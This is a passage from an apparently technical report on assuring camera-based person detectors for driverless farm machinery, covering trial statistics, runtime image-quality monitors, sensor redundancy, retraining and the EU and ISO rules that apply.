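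Scoping begins with a requirement that could apply to any technology, such as "report every person before they come within 10.2 m of the camera". In the next stage, developers turn this into a requirement they can measure on a network. In a road traffic example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 m away. This becomes a requirement that every bounding box the network draws around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

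The translation is easy to get wrong. A network that never draws a box meets the 10% rule, because the rule covers only the boxes the network draws. The developer also needs requirements for missed people and for how late the network may first report a person. Box size still matters for the tractor, because the software estimates distance from the pixels inside the box. If half of those pixels show stubble behind the person, the estimate may be several metres too long.

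*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a learned component in a car's automatic emergency brake for pedestrians. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of safety evidence. There seems to be no comparable public safety case for a field machine's person detector, although much of the structure would apply.

AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk, the most difficult number to set, as an input. Its pattern also explicitly assumes that the safety requirements given to the component are correct. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving the acceptable level of risk from an existing system, from standards, or from the views of experts and users. A maker can therefore complete every stage properly for a network that misses one person in 50, if the requirement allowed that rate.

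The method also focuses on networks that developers train on labelled examples before use. This fits the tractor's detector, as long as the detector does not keep learning in the field.

### How many trials the detector claim needs

Suppose a detector misses a person with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no miss in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

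(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the miss probability. A bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a miss. If the detector misses someone once, the same bound needs about 4,700 trials, and with two misses about 6,300. The maker has to fix the number of trials in advance, because testing until the figures look good makes the bound invalid.

At five minutes per trial, 3,000 trials take 250 hours, which is a large but realistic programme. The figure of 1 in 1,000 in the tractor's detector claim comes from this simple model of risk:

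dangerous misses per hour = dangerous encounters per hour × probability of a miss.

A dangerous encounter is one in which the person would end up in the hazard zone unless the tractor stopped. If this happens once in 1,000 hours, and society tolerates one dangerous miss in a million hours, then

p = 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻³.

Both inputs are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. In a field with a popular footpath, a dangerous encounter might occur every ten hours. The tolerable miss probability then falls to 1 in 100,000 and the number of trials rises to 300,000. The maker also needs evidence for the encounter rate. To show with 95% confidence that encounters occur no more than once in 1,000 hours, it would have to observe about 3,000 hours of typical work without one.

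The tolerated rate sounds strict for a single tractor, but a fleet of a thousand, each working 1,000 hours a year, would still average one dangerous miss a year. The rate also has to cover every cause. If the maker reserves half of it for broken cameras, failed brakes and other faults, the network may miss only one person in 2,000, which takes 6,000 trials without a miss to show.

One in a million hours is also the limit for performance level (PL) d, but that limit is meant for component failures, not perception errors. Adler and Klaes (2022) point out that machinery standards do not consider machine learning for safety-relevant behaviour. IEC TS 62998-1 connects sensor errors to the performance levels through a demand rate, but the manufacturer still has to justify that rate and show that a network stays within the limit. Using 10⁻⁶ per hour as a target for missed people allows a reasonable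 comparison with other safety functions, but it does not make the network a PL d component.

### When many trials count as few

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but detector trials rarely are. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, show how much this matters. They tested a camera-based detector for a factory hall, where a robot arm must stop when a person comes near. Their deliberately difficult test set included people who were partly hidden or fully covered by clothing. The detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 marked people, or about 25%.

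The target was PL b, for which the researchers required a value below 10⁻⁵. They calculated that nine images in a row would be enough, because

0.2518⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶.

The formula multiplies the miss rates of successive images, which treats each image as an independent chance to detect the person. Kurzidem and colleagues state that it holds only for statistically independent images without systematic errors, and they found such errors. The detector had trouble with a person bending to tie a shoe and with someone carrying a box that hid most of their body. If one person in four is in a posture that the network never recognises, the miss rate is still 25% after nine images. The real miss rate after nine images lies between the formula's result of four in a million and one in four, and the formula cannot narrow that range.

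The calculation also compares a probability per person with a failure rate per hour, which works only if about one person per hour needs protection. Waiting for nine images would be a further problem on the tractor, because at three images per second they take three seconds, in which the tractor travels 10 m.

Separate trials can be related too. Suppose the maker stages 3,000 encounters as 100 a day on 30 days. Trials on the same day share the light, the dust, the dummy's clothes and the stubble. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent trials with

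n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of trials in a group and ρ measures how similar results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth 3,000/10.9 ≈ 275, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If trials on the same day always gave the same result, they would be worth 30, and the bound would be 10%. The maker gains more from a new farm or a different week than from another hundred runs on the same afternoon. This also limits the value of the Agro-Safety stand's 6,000 measurements a year, because every one has the same dummy on the same concrete.

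Even independent trials can give too low a bound if they don't match the situations the tractor will encounter. If 2,900 trials with a standing dummy and 100 with a crouching one all finish without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.1% overall but 3% for crouching people. If a fifth of the people in dangerous encounters are crouching, because they are repairing a pipe or picking up stones, the tractor could still miss 0.2 × 3% = 0.6% of all the people in such encounters, which is six times the target.

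If the maker ran the 3,000 trials in simulation, where they are easy to run, the bound would apply only to simulated encounters. The sim-to-real gap can easily be larger than one miss in 1,000, and the 300 paired scenes in the earlier example were too few to detect a difference that small.

### Better detection against better warnings

A complete safety argument also has to cover how people behave. Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) included human behaviour in their model of a strawberry robot in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*. The robot moves through polytunnels at night and treats the plants against powdery mildew with ultraviolet light (UVC), which can injure people's eyes. An earlier hazard analysis found the greatest danger at the end of a row, when someone approaches from the side as the robot moves to the next row.

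The researchers divided the robot's surroundings into a red zone up to 3 m away, where the light may cause harm, a yellow zone from 3 to 7 m, and a green zone beyond that. They then described the situation with three state machines, each a list of situations and the rules for moving between them.

- The person is out of range or in the green, yellow or red zone.
- The robot treats a row, changes rows or pauses. It spends about ten times as long in a row as between rows.
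- The detector reports nobody, a person in the green zone or a person in the yellow zone.

At each tick of a common clock, each machine can change state with a set probability. When the detector reports someone, the robot pauses. A program turns the three machines into input for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM calculates probabilities from every possible sequence of states, whereas a simulation would try only a sample. The researchers used it to calculate the probability that, after a given number of ticks, the person is in the red zone while the robot is changing rows. They counted every such case as an injury.

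They compared three detectors. A failed or absent detector never detects anybody. A normal detector detects a person with probability 0.4 in the green zone and 0.7 in the yellow zone, and a high-performance detector does so with probability 0.99 in both. People also differed in their awareness of the danger. A determined person, perhaps curious and unaware of the risk, always takes the next step towards the robot. An aware person takes it with probability 0.5 on entering the green or yellow zone and 0.3 on entering the red zone.

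Without a working detector, the probability of injury was above 0.1. The normal detector reduced the risk by a factor of about 10 and the high-performance detector by about 100. Greater awareness also lowered the risk, but not to an acceptable level on its own. For this robot, spending money on a better detector would therefore reduce the risk more than spending it on better warnings.

That conclusion depends on the chosen numbers. If an aware person gets one chance to take each step, they reach the red zone in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 7.5% of approaches, so awareness can reduce the risk by a factor of about 13 at most. A warning that kept nearly everyone away would reduce the modelled risk much further. The detection probabilities are also assumptions, and nobody measured them on this robot. The model is still useful before buying a detector because it shows how much one with a detection probability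 of 0.99 would reduce the risk.

Adam and colleagues equate the two reductions with safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2. But a reduction factor alone is not enough to establish a SIL, because the standard requires measures against systematic faults as well. The model also underestimates the risk from such faults. Its next state depends only on its present one, so at every tick the detector has a new 99% chance of finding a person it has just missed. The detector would not have that chance if the person were in a posture the network had not learned to recognise.

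The tractor's maker could build a similar model and replace the assumed values with upper bounds from trials. A detector that finds 99% of people would then not meet the target of 1 miss per 1,000 people, because it misses ten times as many.

### Checking the camera image during work

The maker can test only some of the conditions the tractor will meet, so it makes sense to check during work whether current conditions are acceptable. A runtime monitor is a separate function that does this by checking whether the detector's input or output can be trusted, and it can slow or stop the machine if not.

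A monitor can be simple. In *Explicit Image Quality Detection Rules for Functional Safety in Computer Vision*, Ingibergsson, Kraft and Pagh Schultz treat an overexposed image as a hazard, because a detector may miss people in it, and propose rules for image quality. One such rule might reject any image in which more than a tenth of the pixels are pure white. An engineer can read and check this rule like other code, but it catches only one of the many defects a camera can have.

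The Technical University of Munich and the electronics company Sensor-Technik Wiedemann developed a learned alternative for farm machines, the Image Quality Safety Model (IQSM). It estimates from each camera image how confident one can be that the camera will do a particular detection task safely. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the IQSM can alert the operator or trigger another action. *Image quality safety model for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which had a validation accuracy of about 90%.

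Lee, Schätzle and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality*, tested a later version of the IQSM on 1,592 images that were clear, dirty, foggy, covered with raindrops or overexposed. It classified them as safe or unsafe with accuracies from 97.6% to 98.9%. MIRMI's *ICRA 2025* (2025), a news page from the university's robotics institute, also reports accuracy of about 98% in predefined hazardous scenarios.

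These are good results for a difficult task, but accuracy combines two different errors. At 98%, the model would misclassify about 32 of the 1,592 images. Rejecting clear images would make the tractor stop too often, while accepting foggy ones would let it keep driving when its detector may be unreliable. At three images per second, wrongly rejecting even 2% of images would produce 216 alarms an hour, so the tractor would have to wait for several rejected images in a row before reacting.

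An invented example shows how much a monitor can contribute. Suppose that one encounter in ten happens with a poor image, in which the detector misses 20% of people, and that it misses 0.1% in good images. Without a monitor, the overall miss rate is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%.

If a monitor catches 98% of the poor images and the tractor stops each time, the rate falls to

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.13%.

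That is a sixteenfold improvement. Most of the remaining misses occur in good images, and no check of image quality would prevent them.

### Outside the predefined scenarios

The list of test images does not include the most important condition for the tractor, a dust cloud from its own harrow. Dust resembles fog in some ways, but it is brown and patchy and can cover only the part of the image where a person is standing. The IQSM might recognise dust as unsafe, but its published accuracy does not show whether it would. The developers also told MIRMI that realistic low-quality images were hard to generate.

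Other monitors check for anything unfamiliar instead of particular defects. Keser et al. use a large pretrained image model to compare each new image with the detector's training images. Their method, designed for road vehicles, distinguishes a change in conditions, such as fog, from new content, such as a kind of animal absent from those images. On a tractor, this could flag a spider's web on the lens or an unusual crop without anyone having listed it in advance.

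A monitor that compares whole images with its training images may fail to flag a worker bending over in bright, clean air, a case that worst-case testing also tends to overlook. The image is sharp and the stubble is familiar. With a 90° field of view, a crouching person 10 m away fills less than 0.2% of the image, so the result of the comparison may barely change. If the monitor and the detector share training images, both may also perform poorly on the same unusual scene.

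The maker also has to decide what the tractor does after a warning. Stopping is the safest response, but it could halt harrowing on a dry day. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that a car's pedestrian emergency braking system keep working when image quality is poor, but use its output more cautiously. A tractor could similarly slow down. At 4 km/h it stops in 1.3 m, so it needs to detect people at 6.3 m instead of 10.2 m. The maker would then have to show that the detector is reliable at 6.3 m in the dust that triggered the warning.

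### Redundant sensors and common causes

Adding another sensor can reduce the evidence needed to show that the network is safe. Hawkins and colleagues note that a redundant component without machine learning may lower the assurance burden on the learned one, and a human supervisor can do the same. They add that the developer must consider how supervisors behave, including their tendency to trust automation too much.

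If a camera and a radar miss people independently, each can miss one person in 32 and the pair will still miss only about one in 1,000. The maker could support a miss rate of one in 32 with about 95 clean trials for each sensor, instead of running 3,000 on the pair. The assumption of independence then replaces some 2,900 trials, so it needs evidence of its own. Misses that both sensors share, as with the people lying motionless in the stubble in the earlier example, can cancel most of the gain.

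Engineers call the reason for such shared misses a common cause of failure. Functional safety standards address common causes in hardware with measures such as separate cables and different component types, but these measures do not address the causes that perception adds. Mud from one wheel can cover both sensors, and a ridge of soil can hide a child from both. A fault in the shared clock can pair a camera image with an older radar reading. If the same team labelled the training data for both networks and overlooked people lying down, both networks will have the same weakness even though their sensors are physically different.

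Berk et al. (2018) listed the statistical dependence of errors between sensor technologies among the problems that research on automated driving had not fully solved. Their work also includes a method that uses overlapping sensors to estimate error rates without a separate record of what was there. This could be valuable on farms, where nobody labels a season's recordings. When the radar reports a person and the camera does not, one of them is wrong, and an engineer can find out which. But if every sensor misses a person, there is no disagreement to investigate, so the maker also needs staged encounters with a dummy at a known position and all sensors running together.

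A second detection method can help more than a second sensor if it works on a different principle. Kurzidem and colleagues added conventional motion detection to their neural network so that the system would notice someone in an unusual posture as long as they moved. Their cameras hang from a ceiling, so moving objects stand out. Motion detection is less useful on a moving tractor, because the whole field moves in the camera's view and the person most in need of protection may be lying still. A laser scanner that stops the tractor for any sufficiently large object would be a closer equivalent, but tall weeds would cause false alarms.

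The German SafeAI project worked on how to combine such parts in one machine. It ran from April 2021 to September 2024 and covered farm machines and municipal vehicles, such as street maintenance vehicles. In *Autonomes Fahren bei mobilen Arbeitsmaschinen*, Strobel (2025) describes the work of the company InMach. The team developed a safety-oriented electrical and electronic architecture (the arrangement of sensors, computers and connections) and some of its control nodes. It integrated neural networks that detect objects (YOLOv7) and estimate distance (Depth Anything V2) into this architecture and ran them on compact Nvidia computers. The team also evaluated cameras, lidar and radar under real outdoor conditions.

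Such architectures commonly separate the neural network from a simpler safety controller. The network needs a fast computer, which is hard to certify to a high performance level. The controller does little except check that a valid message arrives on time and apply the brakes if one does not. This protects people if the fast computer crashes or freezes, but not if the network fails to detect a person kneeling in the path and sends a valid, timely message that the path is clear. Using one network for detection and another for distance does not solve this problem, and if both use the same image, a single splash of mud can cause errors in both.

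SafeAI's prototypes were meant as assistance systems, and the team evaluated them more on municipal machines than on farm machines. Strobel notes that people in urban scenes are often partly or completely hidden, so some of the experience should be useful for crops. But an assistance system supports a driver who remains responsible, and a safety case for a driverless tractor cannot rely on one.

### After retraining

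Suppose the tractor passes its 3,000 trials, and a year later the developers retrain the network with images of people bending over. The new version will probably detect more people who are bending over, but because its weights have changed throughout, it may also miss some people whom the old version detected. Strictly, the bound of 1 in 1,000 applies only to the old version, which is no longer in use.

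Much of the safety case still holds when the maker replaces the network, because the brake tests, the survey of how often people enter the field and the dust measurements do not depend on the network's weights. The timing tests need repeating if the new network is larger. The maker has to rebuild the evidence for the detector claim and for any monitor tuned to the old network's weaknesses. If the maker also replaces the camera, the sensor claim needs new evidence.

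Retesting is practical if the maker kept the raw images from all 3,000 encounters, because the new network can process them in a few hours, up to the point in each encounter at which the tractor first braked. The developers must keep these recordings out of the training data and avoid using them to choose between versions. By the definition of the 95% bound, a network that misses one person in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a miss. If the developers try ten such versions, each on fresh trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing a single set of recordings adds the risk of tuning the network to those scenes. A careful maker therefore reserves some encounters for testing the final version and stages new ones every season.

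The evidence can also become invalid when the crop or the workers' clothing changes, even if the network stays the same. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, address such changes by training a monitor to recognise when the performance of a component in use is falling, so that its assurance can continue to hold. On a tractor, the monitor would not know which people the detector had missed. It would have to infer the decline from the images alone, and the maker would need trials to show how often that inference is right.

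## What regulators and standards ask of learned detectors

A maker's safety case must also satisfy the law. From 20 January 2027, the main law for most field robots sold in Europe will be the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive. It sets binding safety goals and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. When the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that machines built to it meet the goals the standard covers.

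### Robots, tractors and harrows

The Machinery Regulation excludes agricultural tractors covered by Regulation 167/2013, under which an authority approves a vehicle model before it is sold (type approval). That regulation defines a tractor as a vehicle that can travel at 6 km/h or more and mainly pulls, carries or powers other equipment. The weeding robot Oz moves at 0.4 m/s (about 1.4 km/h), so it counts as machinery. A driverless version of a large conventional tractor is probably still a tractor.

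The tractor with the disc harrow comes under both the Machinery Regulation and Regulation 167/2013. The Machinery Regulation covers the harrow as interchangeable equipment. The camera and the network that protect people from the harrow are on the tractor, which Regulation 167/2013 covers, but lawmakers wrote that regulation for tractors with a driver.

KAN avoids this split in its position paper by applying the Machinery Regulation's definition of autonomous mobile machinery to the combination of tractor and implement. This makes sense for safety, because a harrow is equally dangerous to people whichever law applies, but it does not settle which rules the maker of a type-approved tractor must follow.

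### Duties for an autonomous machine

Under the Machinery Regulation, makers can protect people from an autonomous mobile machine by enclosing its working zone with guards or protective devices, or by fitting the machine with devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. The maker's risk assessment determines whether one measure is enough or both are needed. Fencing is rarely practical on open farmland, so protection there depends mainly on the detector.

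The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when it is carrying out a remote supervisor's command. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see its movement and working area, directly or on a screen. The machine must be unable to operate if the supervisory function is inactive. These provisions set no limit on how many machines one person may supervise.

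Some of the general rules for control systems also affect a learned detector:

- The system must withstand external influences, including unintended ones, where the circumstances and risks call for it.
- Errors in its logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command.

The last rule in effect requires a runtime monitor, because the tractor has to stop when dust keeps the camera from protecting people.

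A literal reading of these rules would exclude every learned detector, since each one sometimes misses a person and the machine then keeps moving. But the European Union also accepts that the state of the art may not allow a maker to reach every goal, in which case the maker must come as close as possible. The acceptable number of misses therefore depends on the state of the art, which no document defines for detecting people in fields.

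The rules on records leave a similar gap. The machine must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. If it has self-evolving behaviour, it must also keep data on its safety-related decisions for one year. At three images per second, a tractor that works 1,000 hours a year makes 10.8 million such decisions, and the regulation does not specify which data to keep for each. If the maker stores only detections and stop commands, the records will not show that the detector missed a person.

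### When an independent body must check the detector

Most makers of machinery assess their own products. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions. Part A includes safety components and built-in systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". For these, the maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The notified body can examine a representative machine, approve and monitor the maker's quality system, or check every machine.

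Part B includes protective devices that detect people. Makers of these devices may assess their own products only if they fully follow harmonised standards for the category and those standards cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they need a notified body too, as the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm.

Nearly all the detectors discussed so far are frozen, meaning their weights do not change after training. Whether a frozen network has "self-evolving behaviour" is disputed, and the regulation's list of definitions does not include the term.

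The certification company Intertek reads the EU Machinery Regulation's category of "self-evolving behaviour" broadly. Its *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* (2025) argues that the risk comes from the adaptive nature of machine learning as well as from continued learning, so safety systems with static, pre-trained models would generally fall into the category. It calls this a capability-based approach. *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026), an industry slide deck from Austria's Metalltechnische Industrie, instead places fully trained AI outside the category, citing recital 55 in the regulation's explanatory preamble. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since certification companies gain work from the broad reading and manufacturers save money under the narrow one.

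The wording fits the narrow reading better. Annex III requires makers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of such behaviour over the machine's life, and mentions changes during a "learning phase". A frozen network does not evolve after sale. But the purpose of Part A supports the broad reading. Reasons for listing a product there include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technology, and both apply to a frozen person detector.

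The dispute matters most for detectors that a manufacturer builds into its own robot. The regulation defines a safety component as something placed on the market independently, so Part B's entry on protective devices does not seem to cover a built-in detector.

| How the frozen network reaches the market | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sells it separately as a safety component | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover every requirement |
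| The maker builds it into its own robot | Notified body, for that system only | The maker assesses it |

Under the narrow reading, a company that develops its own detector could therefore avoid the independent check required for the same detector sold separately. That is hard to justify on safety grounds, because the person in front of the robot faces the same risk in both cases.

The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation that could help. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from a supplier of safety software, reports that on 5 November 2026 the expert group approved four draft chapters, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The drafting group had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished. The Commission told the expert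 group in April that even the finished guide will not be binding. At the same meeting, in a discussion of seat belts, member states pointed out that courts would ultimately follow the legal text.

Certificates issued under the 2006 directive remain valid until they expire, but the products they cover must also meet the new requirements that apply to them, including those on AI. The maker can obtain a supplementary certificate limited to AI safety, cyber safety or both.

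### What the Digital Omnibus changed

A learned detector in a machine was also due to be regulated under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. For high-risk AI in Section B products, only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly, such as the one that defines which systems are high-risk.

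In principle, the maker of a vision system that detects humans no longer needs separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives such a system as an example of the AI affected by this change.

The AI requirements are due to return through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them to Annex III through delegated acts, detailed rules that it adopts under powers from the legislators. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until harmonised standards on high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can use those adopted under the AI Act, according to *Regulation (EU)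 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

From January 2027, makers will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general requirements for about 18 months before the detailed AI rules apply. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk AI in products to August 2028, so makers would have faced this gap even without the move to Section B.

The digital rights network EDRi opposed the move. Its *AI Omnibus deal* describes it as part of a rollback of AI safeguards that pushes AI in machinery towards sector rules. EUROGIP, which is more neutral, notes that legislators intended to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, and that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

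The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare, and sufficiently representative data. It does not specify how many people a detector may miss, which is the main question for person detection, and the delegated acts would not answer it either if they copied the AI Act faithfully.

These requirements might also not apply to some detectors. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act classes a safety component as high-risk only if the law on the product also requires a third-party assessment. A frozen, built-in detector may not need that assessment if it falls outside Part A of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I, and so may not count as high-risk. Whether the 2028 requirements apply to it could therefore depend on the meaning of "self-evolving".

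Type-approved tractors were already in Section B. Article 103 of the AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, applies the Act's requirements to them through future delegated acts under Regulation 167/2013.

### ISO 18497 and its test cases

The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to detect people but does not specify how. For farm machines, that detail should come from ISO 18497. The 2024 edition has four parts and covers partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous machinery.

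Part 1 sets out the principles of machine design and the vocabulary. Part 2 covers obstacle protection systems, which detect an obstacle and make the machine respond. Part 3 covers autonomous operating zones, the areas where a machine may work without a driver. Part 4 gives methods for checking that the machine meets the requirements. For the tractor in the stubble, Part 2 applies to the camera, the network and the command to brake, Part 3 to the field, and Part 4 to the trials.

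A test in such a standard can easily mislead when the detector is a neural network. Steen, Christiansen and colleagues at Aarhus University showed this in 2016 by training a network to find the barrel-shaped test obstacle defined in a draft of the first edition. Of the barrels the network reported, 99.9% were real in row crops and 90.8% in grass mowing, but it did not report people in the images. A laser scanner would usually detect both, whereas a network trained on barrels has learned only what barrels look like.

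More varied test objects would make this kind of failure less likely, but the tests would still need people in many postures and surroundings. The workshop held by VDMA and the Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF) in early 2024 judged the test cases insufficient, but the new edition appeared that same year, so this judgement alone does not show that the final text is inadequate. However, KANBrief's *Driverless* (2025) reports that occupational safety representatives were still dissatisfied with the international documents on autonomous farm machinery.

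The working group on sensor testing that followed the workshop does not seem to have published a finished test catalogue or any pass marks. The AI-TEST-FIELD results that LEMKEN is taking to the VDMA task force could help, because they include recordings of dummies in real crops.

### Why ISO 25119 does not fill the gap

Removing the driver can raise the agricultural performance level (AgPL) that ISO 25119 requires, because the level depends partly on how well someone could avoid the harm. If the steering fails on an ordinary tractor, the driver may still be able to brake, but a driverless tractor has nobody to do that.

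Even the highest agricultural performance level (AgPL) in ISO 25119 sets no limit on how often a working network may miss a person. The standard also includes a procedure for changing a control system after development. A manufacturer that replaces the network can use this procedure to decide which parts of the system to retest, but still needs its own criterion for whether the new network detects people well enough.

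### KAN's demands and the industry's answer

KAN's position is dated June 2025, although KANBrief gives July as the month of adoption. It grew out of a discussion the previous February that included employers, employees, accident insurers, agriculture ministries and sensor researchers from Osnabrück. The SVLFG, Germany's social insurance body for agriculture, had been receiving questions from farmers and manufacturers and wanted a common position.

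KAN treats the detection of people as part of the protection that European machinery law requires, and wants it to follow recognised good practice. It also extends the tractor's safety system to the implement. The tractor should detect what is attached to it and not move off if the combination is unsafe. Hazard assessments should also allow for changes during work, such as another machine entering the area.

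The participants deliberately left out technical details so that manufacturers and standards committees could follow current practice as it develops. As a result, KAN's requirement to detect "sufficiently reliably" has no numerical threshold, and two manufacturers with very different miss rates could both claim to meet it.

KAN does not oppose driverless machines and expects them to reduce stress and exposure to dust, heat, vibration and pesticides. Climbing on and off machines accounts for at least half of the accidents with manually operated farm machinery, and a machine without a driver would largely remove that risk. A requirement too strict for any driverless machine to meet would therefore result in injuries that such machines could have prevented.

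Manufacturers do not seem to have published a reply to KAN's position. But KANBrief mentions that some manufacturers had asked safety experts for advice on their own initiative, and the VDMA and AEF workshop shows that the industry shares at least part of the criticism. Both sides appear to agree that current tests are inadequate, but they have not yet agreed on what a detector should achieve.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

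ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, deals with AI in safety functions across all industries. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- In Class I, engineers can apply the existing functional safety standards.
- In Class II, those standards are not enough, but other methods can show that the technology has the properties it needs.
- In Class III, no suitable set of methods is known.

The report also distinguishes AI systems by how much influence they have. A network that decides by itself whether the tractor brakes needs more scrutiny than one that only helps an engineer during development. The tractor's frozen detector would probably belong in Class II, with methods such as data checks, staged trials and a runtime monitor. But the class depends on what a developer can show, so a network that keeps learning in the field belongs in Class III if nobody can find convincing methods for it.

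TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is planned as a more demanding successor, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It could give a notified body a list of things to check, but it is unlikely to set a limit on how often a detector may miss people in wheat, because it has to work for products as different as factory robots, trains and medical devices.

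Road vehicle standards address perception in more depth. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with dangerous behaviour that occurs even though nothing in the system has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to AI and covers safety requirements, data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring in use. Farm machinery developers can borrow much of this, as AI-TEST-FIELD did when it looked for conditions that might trigger a failure.

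The evidence behind the method is harder to transfer to agriculture. Carmakers can use traffic counts, accident databases and millions of kilometres of recorded driving to estimate how often pedestrians cross a road. No comparable records show how often people enter fields where machines are working. Roads also have marked lanes and fairly stable surfaces, while a harrow changes the ground and raises dust. Cars rarely need to detect a worker lying under a crop canopy, and they do not tow implements with steel disks.

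The two documents also build on the road vehicle system of safety levels, which differs from the AgPL in ISO 25119, so a farm machinery maker would have to justify its own translation between the two systems. Neither document sets a universal miss rate. The developer must justify an acceptable level of risk for the function in question, so a tractor maker would still have to choose a miss rate even if everything else in the documents applied perfectly to tractors.

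### California and the United Kingdom

California's workplace safety rules require an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment in motion, so driverless tractors can work only where no employees are present. A better detector gives the maker no legal advantage under this rule. The rule protects workers from an unproven system, but it also gives makers little opportunity to collect evidence of how their systems perform around people.

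BS 8646, a British code of practice from 2023, concentrates on how farms use autonomous machines. It makes recommendations to the people who plan and supervise the work, for example on assessing site risks. Following these recommendations can reduce the number of people who come near a machine, which a safety case can take into account, but does not establish how well the machine detects those who do.

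### The missing criteria

The table compares the main documents on four questions that a maker of a learned detector must answer. "None" means the document sets no specific criterion for a learned person detector, even if one of its general duties is relevant.

| Document | Acceptable miss rate | Required test set | Criterion for valid simulation | Rule for model updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | None | None | None | Version log, and rules on substantial modification |
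| AI Act requirements due by 2028 | None, but the maker declares accuracy | Representative data, no fixed set | None | Monitoring after sale |
| ISO 18497 | None | Test cases, which the 2024 workshop judged insufficient | None | None |
| ISO 25119 | None, because its limits apply to control system failures | None | None | General procedure for changes |
| IEC TS 62998-1 and Part 3 | Limits on dangerous errors for each class | No minimum set of images | Rules for building and verifying models | Duty to analyse changes |
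| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None | None | None | Guidance only |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | The developer justifies it | The developer justifies it | The developer justifies it | Process for managing changes |

IEC TS 62998-1 comes closest to setting an acceptable miss rate, with limits for each class, but it gives no practical method for showing that a neural network meets them. None of the documents specifies how closely a simulated field must match a real one before a simulated detection counts as evidence.

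A weakness of the European Union's rules on updates is that a planned change to a machine is not a substantial modification, even if it makes the machine more dangerous. To meet the definition, a change must be one the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, must create a new hazard or increase a risk, and must require new protective devices or measures for stability or strength. If a manufacturer retrains its network every winter, as planned, and the new version misses more kneeling people, the update does not meet the definition.

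The maker remains responsible for the safety of the machines it sells. If a notified body examined the original type, the maker must tell that body about changes that could affect compliance. But no rule specifies how many trials a new version of the detector must pass, or whether it may perform worse on one group of people if it performs better overall. The AI Act's rule on reassessing high-risk systems after substantial modifications is outside the sections that the 2028 delegated acts must reflect.

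### Fixed limits or the maker's own argument

A fixed limit would make detectors comparable. Now, a maker that tests 200 easy encounters and one that tests 3,000 difficult ones can both call their detector safe, and a farmer has no simple way to compare the two detectors. Small companies would also know what they must achieve before they spend money on development, and a notified body could reject a weak detector without having to refute every assumption in its safety case.

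The same miss rate leads to very different risks in different places. In the earlier example, dangerous encounters were 100 times as frequent beside a popular footpath as in a quiet field, so the same detector would have 100 times as many dangerous misses beside the footpath. A single miss-rate limit strict enough for the footpath could keep slow robots out of fenced orchards where they would do little harm.

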